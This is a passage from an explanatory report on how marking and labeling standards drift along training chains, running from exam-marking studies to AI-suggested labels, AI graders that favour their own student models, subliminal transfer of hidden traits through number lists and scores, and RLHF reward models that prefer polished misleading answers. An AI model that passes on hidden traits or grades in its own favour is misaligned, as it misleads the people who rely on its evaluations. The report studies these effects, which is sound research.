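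The researchers could not observe those discussions. They worked from the board's existing records and did not assign examiners to supervisors at random, so abler examiners may have ended up in the same teams. The supervisors had also trained on the same five photocopies. They were not supposed to reveal the marks, but some may have given more useful hints about those scripts than others. Hints alone would not explain why teams that were more accurate on the photocopies also tended to be more accurate on other scripts. The correlation between teams' accuracy under the two sets of checks was 0.41.

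A bigger limitation is that Baird and colleagues measured the size of errors but ignored their direction. A team's average error is four points whether everyone marks four points too high or half the team marks four too high and the other half four too low. The error is systematic only in the first case, and the results can't show how many of the less accurate teams had a systematic error. Baird and colleagues cite an earlier study of an economics exam, by Hoskens and Wilson, in which one team was significantly harsher than the others, so a team can share a bias.

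For the same reason, the results cannot be used to estimate r in the design effect formula. The variances in the table give a correlation of about 0.17 between the sizes of errors made by two examiners on the same team, but r also depends on the direction of the errors.

The comparison between the two sets of checks is less reliable because a different person set the correct mark, that person could see the examiner's mark, and the scripts were different.

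Visible marks can themselves strongly influence a second marker. Meadows and Billington describe a 1979 experiment by Murphy in which experienced examiners re-marked scripts. The correlation between markings was about 0.95 when examiners could see the earlier marks and comments and about 0.85 when they could not. McVey found in 1975 that a second marker tends to "lock" to the first marker's judgment. This would make errors look smaller in supervisors' checks even if supervisors had no influence on their teams. But locking cannot fully explain the results if every supervisor moved equally far toward every examiner's mark, because the spread between teams and the spread between individuals should then both shrink or both stay about the same, and instead one fell and the other rose.

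Massey and Foulkes point out that a second examiner who sees the first mark may use it as extra information and reach a fairer mark, an argument Meadows and Billington also report. This is a good reason to show the first mark when the aim is to settle one student's result, but showing it is a poor way to measure how accurate the first examiner was.

The choice of scripts could explain part of the rise in variance between individuals. Each examiner sent in five originals from a different pile, and some piles are harder to mark. A study by Pinot de Moira, in the same review, found that the types of school in an examiner's pile affected accuracy far more than the examiner's background did. An examiner with a hard pile would therefore look weak. Examiners could also have picked scripts that made their marking look good, though Baird and colleagues think they had little time to do so.

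Finally, the principal examiner's mark is not always the only defensible one. Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a paper for Ofqual, argues that where marking is partly subjective, a match with the principal examiner is better described as agreement than as accuracy. But the principal examiner's mark is still the right comparison for testing whether a standard is passed down a hierarchy intact, because it is the standard the board meant to pass on.

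### Groups that move away from the principal examiner together

In *Marking consistency studies*, a later Ofqual study, Holmes, Morin and colleagues measured the direction as well as the size of marking differences on 23 exam papers from the summers of 2016 and 2017. For each paper, they usually recruited the principal examiner, two supervisors and five ordinary examiners, and had all of them mark the same 100 scripts without seeing one another's marks.

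Most of the gap in marking lay between the principal examiner and everyone else, and the extra tier added little. Averaged over all papers, supervisors and ordinary examiners were both more lenient than the principal examiner by 2.0% of the maximum mark. When direction was ignored, supervisors had a slightly smaller average error, at 6.6% compared with 7.4% for ordinary examiners.

On some papers, the whole group had moved a long way. A positive figure in this table means that the group was more lenient. (AS exams cover roughly the first half of an A level.)

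| Paper | Average difference from the principal examiner | Average difference from the group's median mark |
|---|---|---|
| AS history, OCR | +11.2% | −0.4% |
| AS English literature, Pearson | +9.5% | +0.2% |
| GCSE English literature, Pearson | −6.3% | −0.5% |
| GCSE mathematics, AQA | −0.1% | −0.2% |

The last column is close to zero for every paper because a group's marks always centre on the group's own middle. A board that compared the history examiners only with one another would have found nothing wrong with their average standard. In mathematics, where the mark scheme leaves little to interpret, there was hardly any gap.

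The marking took place about eight months after the original exams, and Holmes and colleagues could not rule out that the principal examiners' own standards had drifted since then. On the history paper, the other examiners might have been applying the summer's standard correctly, and the principal examiner may have departed from it. Marks that the principal examiner gave in the summer would show whether this had happened, but the 100 scripts had none that the study could use as a fixed reference.

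The averages are also limited because they combine papers on which the group was too lenient with papers on which it was too harsh, and because the researchers left out examiners whose marking the principal examiner had rated as problematic. The study didn't compare supervisors with the teams they had trained, so it can't confirm the team differences of 2003.

### Trials of meetings and example scripts

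If training-day discussions create differences between teams, changing the discussions should change the marks. *Tools for the trade* (Greatorex, Baird and Bell, 2002) describes two trials that tested parts of this idea.

In the first trial, 45 GCSE history examiners marked a small sample of scripts and then formed three groups. One group held a meeting where the principal examiner decided how to interpret the mark scheme. The second group met and agreed on an interpretation through discussion, and the third had no meeting. All of them then marked a second sample. The groups did not differ significantly in reliability, meaning how consistently different examiners marked.

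According to AQA's *What makes marking reliable*, a summary of the published version, the examiners without a meeting still received the mark scheme and example scripts. The trial therefore tested what a meeting adds for people who already have the principal examiner's materials. Meadows and Billington report that the examiners had marked other papers for 2 to 15 years and may have shared enough unwritten knowledge to do without a discussion. The result may not hold for newcomers.

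This result can be consistent with the large team differences in the 2003 records, because the trial measured the average effect of a meeting, which can be zero even when meetings differ widely. If half of all supervisors bring their teams closer to the standard and the other half lead them away from it, meetings will have no average benefit, but the choice of supervisor will matter a great deal. In the imposed version of the meeting, the principal examiner also interpreted the scheme directly, so no supervisor could distort it. And with 45 examiners in three groups, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

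Some evidence favors meetings. In an American study by Breland and Jones, which Meadows and Billington describe, essay markers who worked together under table leaders had a reliability of 0.75, compared with an average of 0.62 for markers who worked at home from written instructions. But reliability is a form of agreement, and markers who work together may come to share their table's habits, as the observers in the 1970s experiments came to share their partners' habits.

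In a survey after the trial, 35 of the history examiners rated the meeting's usefulness at 6.25 out of 7 on average, the same as the mark scheme and higher than example scripts, at 5.40. Some said that meetings gave them confidence and a sense of belonging to a team. Those are real benefits, but a vendor that judges its training by annotators' satisfaction would learn little about the quality of their labels.

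The other trial varied which example scripts examiners received. GCSE English examiners used a mark scheme whose bands each paired a description of the work with a range of marks. One group received no examples, another received scripts from the middle of each band, and a third received scripts that had only just reached each band. The principal examiner had marked all the examples and explained the marks.

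The size of the examiners' errors did not differ significantly between the groups, but the direction did. Examiners who had seen mid-band scripts marked more harshly than the others. Baird and her co-authors suspected that examiners were used to thinking about the borders between bands and mistook mid-band scripts for borderline ones. Suppose a band covers 16 to 20 marks and the example earned 18. An examiner who thinks it is the weakest acceptable work in the band will give an equally good essay 16 and place anything slightly weaker in the band below.

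Every example carried the principal examiner's own mark, so the bias came from correct training material, as in the crowdsourcing study of product searches. An analysis that ignored the direction of errors, as the analysis of the 2003 records did, would have found no difference between the groups in this trial.

Meadows and Billington write that the examiners without examples were the most accurate, but Greatorex and colleagues report no statistically significant difference in accuracy, so any advantage for that group may have been due to chance. Both accounts of the trial report the harsher marking. Baird and her co-authors recommended examples from across each band, which would make it harder to mistake the middle of a band for its border.

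### Changes in severity during marking

Training can wear off, and examiners can become more lenient or more severe as they mark more scripts. Baird and colleagues cite two studies, one of A levels and one of other national exams in England, that found very little change in examiners' accuracy between the start and end of marking. In the laboratory experiments, by contrast, observers' accuracy fell sharply once training ended.

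Exam marking may stay consistent partly because it takes place in a short period, and because examiners know that someone will check their marking and that they could lose the job. Annotators on a project that runs for a year may drift more.

Older studies did find changes in marking over time. Meadows and Billington cite an unpublished 1952 experiment in which essay markers' average mark tended to rise hour by hour while the marks moved closer together. They also describe a study by Lumley and McNamara in which experienced examiners for a spoken English test differed substantially in harshness even after training. The benefits of training may not have lasted long.

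Statisticians often estimate severity with a many-facet Rasch model. In its simplest form, for an answer that is either right or wrong, the model is

log-odds of a "right" mark = student's ability − question's difficulty − examiner's severity

Common versions of the many-facet Rasch model treat each examiner's severity as fixed. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticizes this assumption because severity may change during a marking session, and the scripts an examiner has just read may influence the next mark.

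Allowing severity to vary over time would help to find one examiner who drifts away from the rest, but it would not by itself reveal a whole group drifting together. If every examiner's severity falls by half a point, the formula gives the same results as if every student's ability had risen by half a point. Telling the two apart requires an outside reference, such as scripts with fixed marks.

### Online training and the supervisor's role

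Most ordinary examiners now train online. Morin, Holmes and Black describe up to three phases in *Online standardisation*. Examiners first read real scripts alongside a provisional mark scheme. They then mark practice scripts and may see the principal examiner's marks and reasons. Finally, they mark a test set, and the result determines whether they can begin live marking. Supervisors still give feedback, often by phone.

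On average, online training seems to work as well as meetings. In a 2011 experiment by Chamberlain and Taylor, which Morin and colleagues summarize, experienced examiners marked 30 scripts before training and 30 after it. The marks of both the online and face-to-face groups moved closer to the principal examiner's, and the type of training made no significant difference. *Standardisation methods, mark schemes and their impact on marking reliability* (2014) reports several studies with similar results, along with savings in time and cost.

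For a training chain, it matters more whether online training reduces the differences between teams. It could, because every examiner sees the principal examiner's marks directly instead of hearing a supervisor explain them. In the correction formula, this raises the weight of the authors' own examples at the lowest tier. But these trials compared average accuracy, which could stay the same while the gaps between teams narrowed or widened.

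Online marking also makes it easier to check examiners without relying on their supervisors. Boards include in each examiner's work some answers that the principal examiner has already marked. Holmes and colleagues found that these checks somewhat overstate how consistently examiners mark. On 15 papers with both kinds of data, the spread of examiners' differences from the principal examiner was 5.2% of the maximum mark in the boards' checks and 7.1% in Ofqual's study. One likely reason is that boards rarely choose answers that are hard to mark, though examiners may also have taken less care in a study that affected no student's grade.

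An examiner can also reach the right total by rewarding the wrong part of an answer, and will then carry that mistake into live marking. Morin and colleagues surveyed 12,681 examiners and watched eight of them train. Some of the eight read the principal examiner's reasons only when their own mark had been different. In the survey, 17% said the practice phase gave them no written reasons at all.

The same could happen to a trainee who thinks the medical-advice line covers only doses. The trainee correctly flags "give two spoonfuls of honey and wait until morning" for a child with a stiff neck, but only because the answer mentions a quantity. The trainee gets a perfect score on that practice item but will still miss the next answer that recommends honey without saying how much.

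## Experiments with AI suggestions and AI graders

A model can enter a training chain at any tier. It can suggest labels to annotators, correct their practice answers or check their finished work, and developers can train the next model on the resulting labels. The vendor may plan the model's use, or annotators may consult a chatbot the vendor has forbidden. Researchers have tested these links one at a time, mostly with models several generations older than today's.

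### Annotators who see a model's labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowd workers made over 7,000 annotations of excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main tests used 200 excerpts about health and vaccination in New York, and workers could give each one any of 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labeled each of these excerpts without help. Other groups of five saw GPT-4's suggested labels, either as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the screen.

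GPT-4's suggestions did not save time, though the researchers had expected them to. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, but some of the extra time may have been spent answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted workers felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as unassisted workers.

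The labels changed far more than the working speed. The table gives the share of the model's labels that the workers also chose.

| Suggestions shown | Chosen by at least 3 of 5 workers | By at least 4 | By all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with GPT-4's labels) | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| GPT-4's labels, in three formats | 81–87% | 56–65% | 28–38% |
| Llama 3.1's labels, as text | 65% | 53% | 30% |

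All five workers had seen the same suggestion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate readings would be. This makes the rise in the last column a less reliable sign of better work than a supervisor would normally assume.

The suggestions also made the models look better than they were. GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 when measured against the majority labels of unassisted workers, and 0.79 when measured against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions as text, although its own labels were the same in both comparisons. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. One label, for people who based their vaccine decisions on data, applied to 4 excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them. A health department that used the assisted labels to learn why people get vaccinated would have given that reason far more weight.

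A second model would have been a poor check on the assisted labels. Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with an F1 score of 0.62, a closer match than either model's labels had with those of the unassisted workers.

The experiment compared labels with the majority view of crowd workers, who often disagreed with each other, so it did not measure accuracy. Assisted workers also saw suggestions for every excerpt, so the experiment could not show whether they would keep GPT-4's reading of the labels or return to their own once the suggestions stopped.

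### How much of the match could be improvement

Experts also move toward a model's labels. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts labeled paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India, using 20 topics. Each expert labeled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions. Their average agreement with GPT-4, measured by kappa, was 0.439 when they worked alone and 0.715 when they saw its suggestions. Agreement was higher with suggestions for every expert and every interview.

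The experts also worked faster with suggestions, at 225 words per minute instead of 96. These averages leave out one expert because of interruptions. That expert was slower with suggestions, and including their times would cut the average speed gain from 133% to 64%.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the experts became anchored to the suggestions. But an expert who overlooks a topic and then accepts a correct suggestion will also match the model more closely. Suppose the fictional annotator Ana labels 100 chatbot answers as harmful or fine. Working alone she matches a model on 80 of them, and with its suggestions she matches it on 92, because she switched 12 labels. With only two possible labels, each switch either corrects a mistake or creates one. If q is the share of switches on which the model was right, then

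change in accuracy = (2q − 1) × share of labels switched

Ana's accuracy rises by 12 points if the model was right on all 12 answers, stays the same if it was right on 6, and falls by 6 points if it was right on 3. She agrees with the model on 92 answers in all three cases, so that number can't be used to tell which one occurred.

Choi and colleagues had no independent labels from which to estimate q, but there is reason to expect both kinds of switch. Suggestions can remind people of labels they would have missed, an error that kept recurring in Bassi and colleagues' meme project. But an earlier stage of Choi and colleagues' study suggests that they can also lead experts to overlook topics. Two experts who drew up a list of topics with GPT-4's help mostly merged or deleted its suggestions and ended with 12 topics, while two who worked without it ended with 27. The final list of 20, which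 all four agreed on, included five topics that GPT-4 had missed, among them policing and surveillance. The suggestions may explain only part of the gap, because there were only two people on each side and they read different interviews.

A newer model would probably be right more often, which would raise q. But annotators who have learned that a model is usually right have less reason to question it when it is wrong. To measure q, a vendor needs correct labels from someone who has not seen the suggestions.

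### A small human bias that a network enlarged

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a bias from people to a model and then to new people, using items that all had known correct answers. Fifty participants each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, with each set shown for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

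The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 judgments, and it called 65% of new sets "more sad". Next, 50 new people gave their own answer, then saw the network's and could change their minds. In a parallel chain, 50 people took the network's place. They studied the first group's answers before judging new sets, and another 50 people then saw these new judgments.

| Share of "more sad" answers (correct share: 50%) | Chain with a network | Chain of people only |
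|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Network or people who learned from the first group | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New people before seeing anyone's answers | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New people's own first answers during the exchange | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The last row counts only the answers people gave before they saw the network's answer for that set, so it measures what they had learned from earlier sets. Their bias grew with practice, from 50.7% "more sad" answers in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. Similar people had lost a slight initial bias during the baseline test, which gave no feedback, so the increase came from seeing the network's answers.

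Noise in the labels explains much of the network's bias. When the researchers trained the network on correct labels, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias. When they changed 3% of the correct labels to "more sad", its bias was 3 points. But when they trained it on random labels that leaned 3 points toward "more sad", it called every set "more sad". Random labels contain no information about which faces are sad, so the best guess for any set is the more common answer. In Griffiths and Kalish's model, learners who always choose the most likely interpretation exaggerate a slight preference in the same way.

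An AI grader could enlarge a vendor's errors in the same way. Suppose annotators flag a random 45% of harmful home remedies. A grader that learns from their labels and always gives the most likely one will flag none. If it instead reports a 45% probability of harm, the client can see that annotators were divided and decide what to do with these answers.

The size of the effect may differ for current graders. Glickman and Sharot trained a small network from scratch, while a large language model has knowledge from earlier training and can take the guideline as input. Participants also had only half a second to judge 12 faces, which gave them good reason to defer to a machine.

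The chain of people was also a limited test of what people pass on. It had only two steps, while the laboratory chains that lost their original rules were mostly longer. Its middle group had a bias of only about 5 points, so the next group had less bias to learn than people who learned from the network. Trust in the source also mattered. When the researchers showed the human answers to a further group and said they came from an AI, the share of "more sad" answers rose from 49.0% in the first block to 54.6% in the last. These people also changed their answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 11% among those who knew the answers came from another participant. A respected reviewer might have a similar influence, though the researchers did not test this.

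### Accurate, biased and noisy feedback

The face experiment resembles a common way to train annotators, in which they label an item and then see someone else's answer. Glickman and Sharot tested this kind of feedback more directly in a second experiment. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. After each estimate, participants saw an answer from one of three simple programs, working with each for 30 rounds. One program was always correct, another gave answers about 25 points too high on average, and the third made random errors as large as the second's.

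With the accurate program, participants' average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. In a follow-up, another 50 people worked only with that program for five blocks. Their error fell by 3.6 points and was still falling at the end. Participants gave their estimates before they saw the program's answer, so they had become better at the task rather than copying. The researchers knew how many dots had moved, so they could measure accuracy and not just agreement with the program.

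The biased program shifted participants' estimates upward by about 2 points. In a follow-up with five blocks, the shift was about 5 points, or a fifth of the program's bias, and the shift grew over time. The noisy program caused no detectable bias, even though its answers were just as far from the truth. A vendor that chooses an AI trainer by its average error could not tell these two programs apart, even though only the biased one would shift annotators' answers in one direction.

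Participants reported that the accurate program had influenced them much more than the biased one, but the two programs' measured influence was the same. Asking annotators whether an AI tool has changed their judgment is therefore a weak check.

Examples can influence people even without feedback. In a third experiment, people chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. They then looked at pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Afterward, they chose white men 38% of the time, up from 32%, while people who had looked at abstract patterns showed no such increase. A vendor that illustrates a guideline with generated pictures could shift annotators' expectations in the same way.

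The experiments were short, and Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the learned bias or accuracy lasted. Their tasks, which used dots and faces, also had correct answers that a program could compute. For harmful medical advice, an AI trainer can only be as accurate as its interpretation of the guideline. A trainer that overlooks home remedies would be biased on those answers even if it were accurate on overdoses.

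### Graders built on judgments that change

Developers often build an AI grader by having a few people grade sample outputs and then adjusting the grader until its grades match theirs. This works only if the people's criteria stay the same. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes a study of nine developers who used a tool called EvalGen to do this. They checked whether a model had correctly listed the people, places and organizations mentioned in 100 tweets. They gave outputs a thumbs up or down, and the tool proposed automatic checks, then kept those that best matched their grades.

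Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two of them at first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to accept lists of mostly proper nouns. The researchers call this "criteria drift" and describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but discover their criteria by grading.

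The tool had suggested most of the criteria, but the developers decided which to keep, so when they changed their minds, they were revising the guideline, and this was not guideline drift. These revisions cause problems when a grader learns from all the grades together, because the early grades follow a rule that the developers have since dropped. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. This made the grades look more consistent but reflect the participant's view less accurately.

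A short written criterion can also hide a disagreement. Two participants wanted no hashtags in the lists, but one meant that "#Nike" should not count as a company, and the other meant that it should be listed as "Nike". The tool gave both the same check for the symbol, which matched only the second person's grades. *Who Validates the Validators?* is a small study of one task, but later designers have taken up its main finding. The scoring tool in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) derives its criteria from comparisons of real outputs instead of asking users to state them at the start.

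People's judgments can also change after an AI grader has been tuned to them. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Both rounds also included the same human-written idea, and participants did not know they would see it again. Between rounds, the team tuned an AI grader to the first set of ratings and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second round.

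The second set of ideas appeared better than the first, but the gain disappeared when Zhang and colleagues subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. If no idea had been repeated, they would have credited the grader with an improvement that might have come from raters becoming more generous.

However, the evidence that raters became more generous is weak. The repeated idea's rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. Correcting for a shift this uncertain could hide a modest real improvement. There is clearer evidence that individual ratings were unstable. Their reliability from one round to the next was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings, so a grader tuned to one person's first answers partly learns temporary variation in that person's judgment.

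### Graders that favor their own students

A grader may also pass its preferences to other models, and then reward them for having those preferences. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then had the large models judge which of two students gave better answers to new questions. For each student, they calculated

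(win rate from its own teacher − average of both judges' win rates) / average of both judges' win rates

and then averaged the result over the two students. If each teacher says its own student won 60% of the comparisons, and the other teacher says that student won 40%, the leakage score is 20%.

| Pair of teachers, who were also the judges | Score with Mistral 7B students | Score with Qwen 2.5 14B students |
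|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect was almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama, perhaps because they had similar preferences. The score compares two judges, so a preference they share cancels out, just as a trainer's error does when a vendor compares two teams with the same trainer. Another possible explanation is that neither model favored its own student, but both showed clear leakage when paired with Gemini.

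Li and colleagues also tested a longer chain, using GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral students. A trained student wrote the answers used to train a new student, which was not trained directly on the original teacher's answers. The score was 23.6% for the first generation, 22.3% for a new student that learned from different prompts, and 19.3% for one that learned from the same prompts. The preference passed through the extra tier almost intact, though this result comes from a single pair of teachers.

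Other conditions weakened the effect. The score fell to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the teacher's series, and to 2.8% when it came from a different series by the same company. It was 5.2% in the setup closest to RLHF, where the teachers only chose between pairs of answers instead of writing answers for the students to imitate. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

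Much of the preference seems to come from style and format. The judges recognized their own students' answers little better than chance, but a small classifier trained to do this identified the right student 82% of the time. With a newer Gemini judge, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair dropped from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model rewrote the answers to remove their style.

To test whether such a judge departs from people's views, the researchers used comparisons that humans had already labeled. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing an answer from one of its students was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting one. Adding a warning about this bias to the prompt did not help. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of labeled examples cut the difference to 7.3 points.

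A company could use one model to check another's evaluations. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, argues that such a hierarchy of graders can become internally consistent while moving away from human judgment, because a shared preference for fluent answers over accurate ones may grow at each level. This is not an experimental result, but the results for second-generation students in Li and colleagues' study make it plausible that such preferences would at least persist.

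### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A reader could in principle notice a teacher's style in its answers, but in subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from seemingly unrelated data (Cloud and colleagues, 2025). *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then train a student, which starts as a copy of the same base model, on the rest. Afterward, the student often names the owl as its favorite animal.

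The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) linked it to low-rank adapters (LoRA), a method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1. Changing the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, could also remove most of the effect. One student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before it was trained by a teacher with a preference for wolves. Afterward, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers under the prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no prompt.

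Feng and colleagues dispute that the adapters themselves are the cause. They trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. A student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But larger adapters also picked up the preference when the researchers penalized large changes to the weights or supplied more number lists. They argue that anything restricting a model to simpler changes makes the hidden trait more likely to transfer. A developer who limits how far training can change a model, hoping to limit side effects, could therefore increase this one.

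Researchers also disagree about whether the teacher and student must be related for traits to transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. A Qwen student trained on numbers generated by a cat-loving OLMo model named the cat 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. In contrast, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture, though it studied base models that had not been trained as chatbots. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. A shared origin seems to strengthen the effect but doesn't seem strictly necessary.

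*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a grader can pass on a trait without writing anything, which is the most relevant question for a labeling chain. Small student models wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, and a judge that had been made to prefer one animal scored them. The student saw only its own lists and the scores. Kim and Choi compared each student with an identical one whose judge preferred a different animal. They planned 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and animals, but dropped two because the lists were unsuitable. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference shifted detectably toward its judge's animal.

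The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several combinations the students' actual answers hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. They also found that judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers could pass undesirable tendencies on to the student's answers, so the effect is not limited to harmless preferences. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift when a biased judge only chose between pairs of number lists, and in some cases a second round of training strengthened it.

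Reading the labels one by one would not reveal such a trait, because no single score is wrong. But the evidence so far suggests that the risk is narrow and is greatest when a grader and the model it trains share a base model. The preferences in Li and colleagues' study passed easily from GPT-4o and Gemini to Mistral and Qwen students, because the students could imitate the style of the text. A client that uses one company's model to write example answers for another company's model therefore has more reason to worry about visible stylistic habits than about hidden signals in numbers.

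## What published RLHF pipelines reveal about their labeling chains

Three papers from 2020 to 2022 describe how OpenAI and Anthropic chose and taught the people whose judgments trained their models. The models are obsolete, but the papers include details relevant to training chains, such as who explained the task and what the researchers checked. Later work shows how reward models and AI graders use such judgments.

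### OpenAI's annotators

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In an earlier project, annotators had liked summaries that the researchers considered poor, so this time the researchers were much more involved in the labeling. They first compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few annotators and drafted instructions. Then they hired a larger group through the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling companies Scale and Lionbridge.

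Newcomers labeled a shared set of summaries during paid training, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept people who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest performers. The researchers also answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes made video calls. In the correction formula, this training and supervision corresponds to a large weight on the researchers' own examples. But annotators also discussed hard cases with one another in the chat room, so they may have learned some of what they knew from peers.

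On the comparisons researchers had labeled most often, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The gap between the two figures is within the margin of error. After researchers discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%. A researcher's first answer therefore often differed from the one the group would settle on, although some of the rise may come from people persuading each other.

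Some of the annotators' disagreement with researchers was random. Taking the most common of three annotators' labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. But most comparisons had only one label because the team wanted as many comparisons as possible.

The team also looked for "labeler drift", a gradual change in annotators' criteria. Most batches included comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and human-written ones. The researchers tracked how often annotators preferred each kind, and the share stayed roughly constant. Few of the projects described so far made any such check. However, this check can miss changes that cancel out, and it cannot detect a misreading that was there from the start.

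*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same approach to InstructGPT, a model that answered general requests. The researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. They looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers. They also graded candidates' written answers to delicate prompts and asked candidates which groups they could identify sensitive speech for.

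Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". One of those preferences was for answers that admitted uncertainty. They told annotators to reward such answers, and they suspect that annotators came to favor hedging and that the reward model learned this from them. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. If the researchers are right, the problem began with their own instructions, at the top of the chain, and could have arisen without any annotator making a mistake.

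### How selection can copy a misreading

A screening test can spread a misreading even if nobody teaches it. Suppose the client's researchers prepare a test of 40 chatbot answers, 12 of which recommend home remedies that would delay urgent care. The researchers are in a hurry and mark these 12 as fine, though they would flag them after careful thought. A nurse who labels all 40 answers correctly matches the researchers on only 28, or 70%, and falls below a 75% cutoff. Another candidate who also overlooks the home remedies and makes four unrelated mistakes matches them on 36, or 90%, and gets the job.

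The new team will agree well with the researchers but will lack the person most likely to point out the researchers' mistake. Strict selection may also bring little benefit to offset this risk. Stiennon and colleagues found that excluding labels from workers with lower agreement did not improve their reward model, though all of those workers had already passed the initial training.

Ouyang and colleagues ran two tests of whether InstructGPT suited only the annotators whose data trained it. In the first, they hired other annotators from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened annotators did. In the second, the researchers split the screened annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators they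 had learned from and 69.6% of choices by the group left out.

The first test is some evidence against harmful selection, because the held-out group could have included people like the rejected nurse. But the test was coarse, because GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, and someone who disagreed with the researchers about home remedies could still have preferred InstructGPT. The second test provides little evidence about selection. All five groups had passed the same screening, so comparing them would not reveal a bias they shared.

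The held-out annotators agreed with one another on 77.3% of comparisons, and the screened ones on 72.6%. Screening therefore did not produce an unusually uniform team, unless the held-out group had easier comparisons. But the same researchers defined the task for both groups. A fuller test would use people who had learned elsewhere what a good answer is, such as doctors judging medical answers by their profession's standards.

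### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave their labelers much less instruction. Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose the better of two replies at each turn, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behavior. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers selected workers by spot-checking their writing, expecting that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be good judges. At the time of this selection, about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data.

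Giving crowdworkers lighter instruction is closer to descriptive annotation, which collects people's own views, and it avoids selecting for workers who share the researchers' interpretation. Crowdworkers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. The lighter instruction may be one reason, but judging open-ended conversations is also a different task from judging summaries, so this figure can't be fairly compared with OpenAI's 77%.

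In a sample of about 320 comparisons, the reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Training on many people's choices can average out some of their random errors, but not their shared habits. For example, crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken web links because they seldom checked facts. In each of its three most confident mistakes in a separate test, the reward model preferred a polished but misleading answer to an honest "I don't know."

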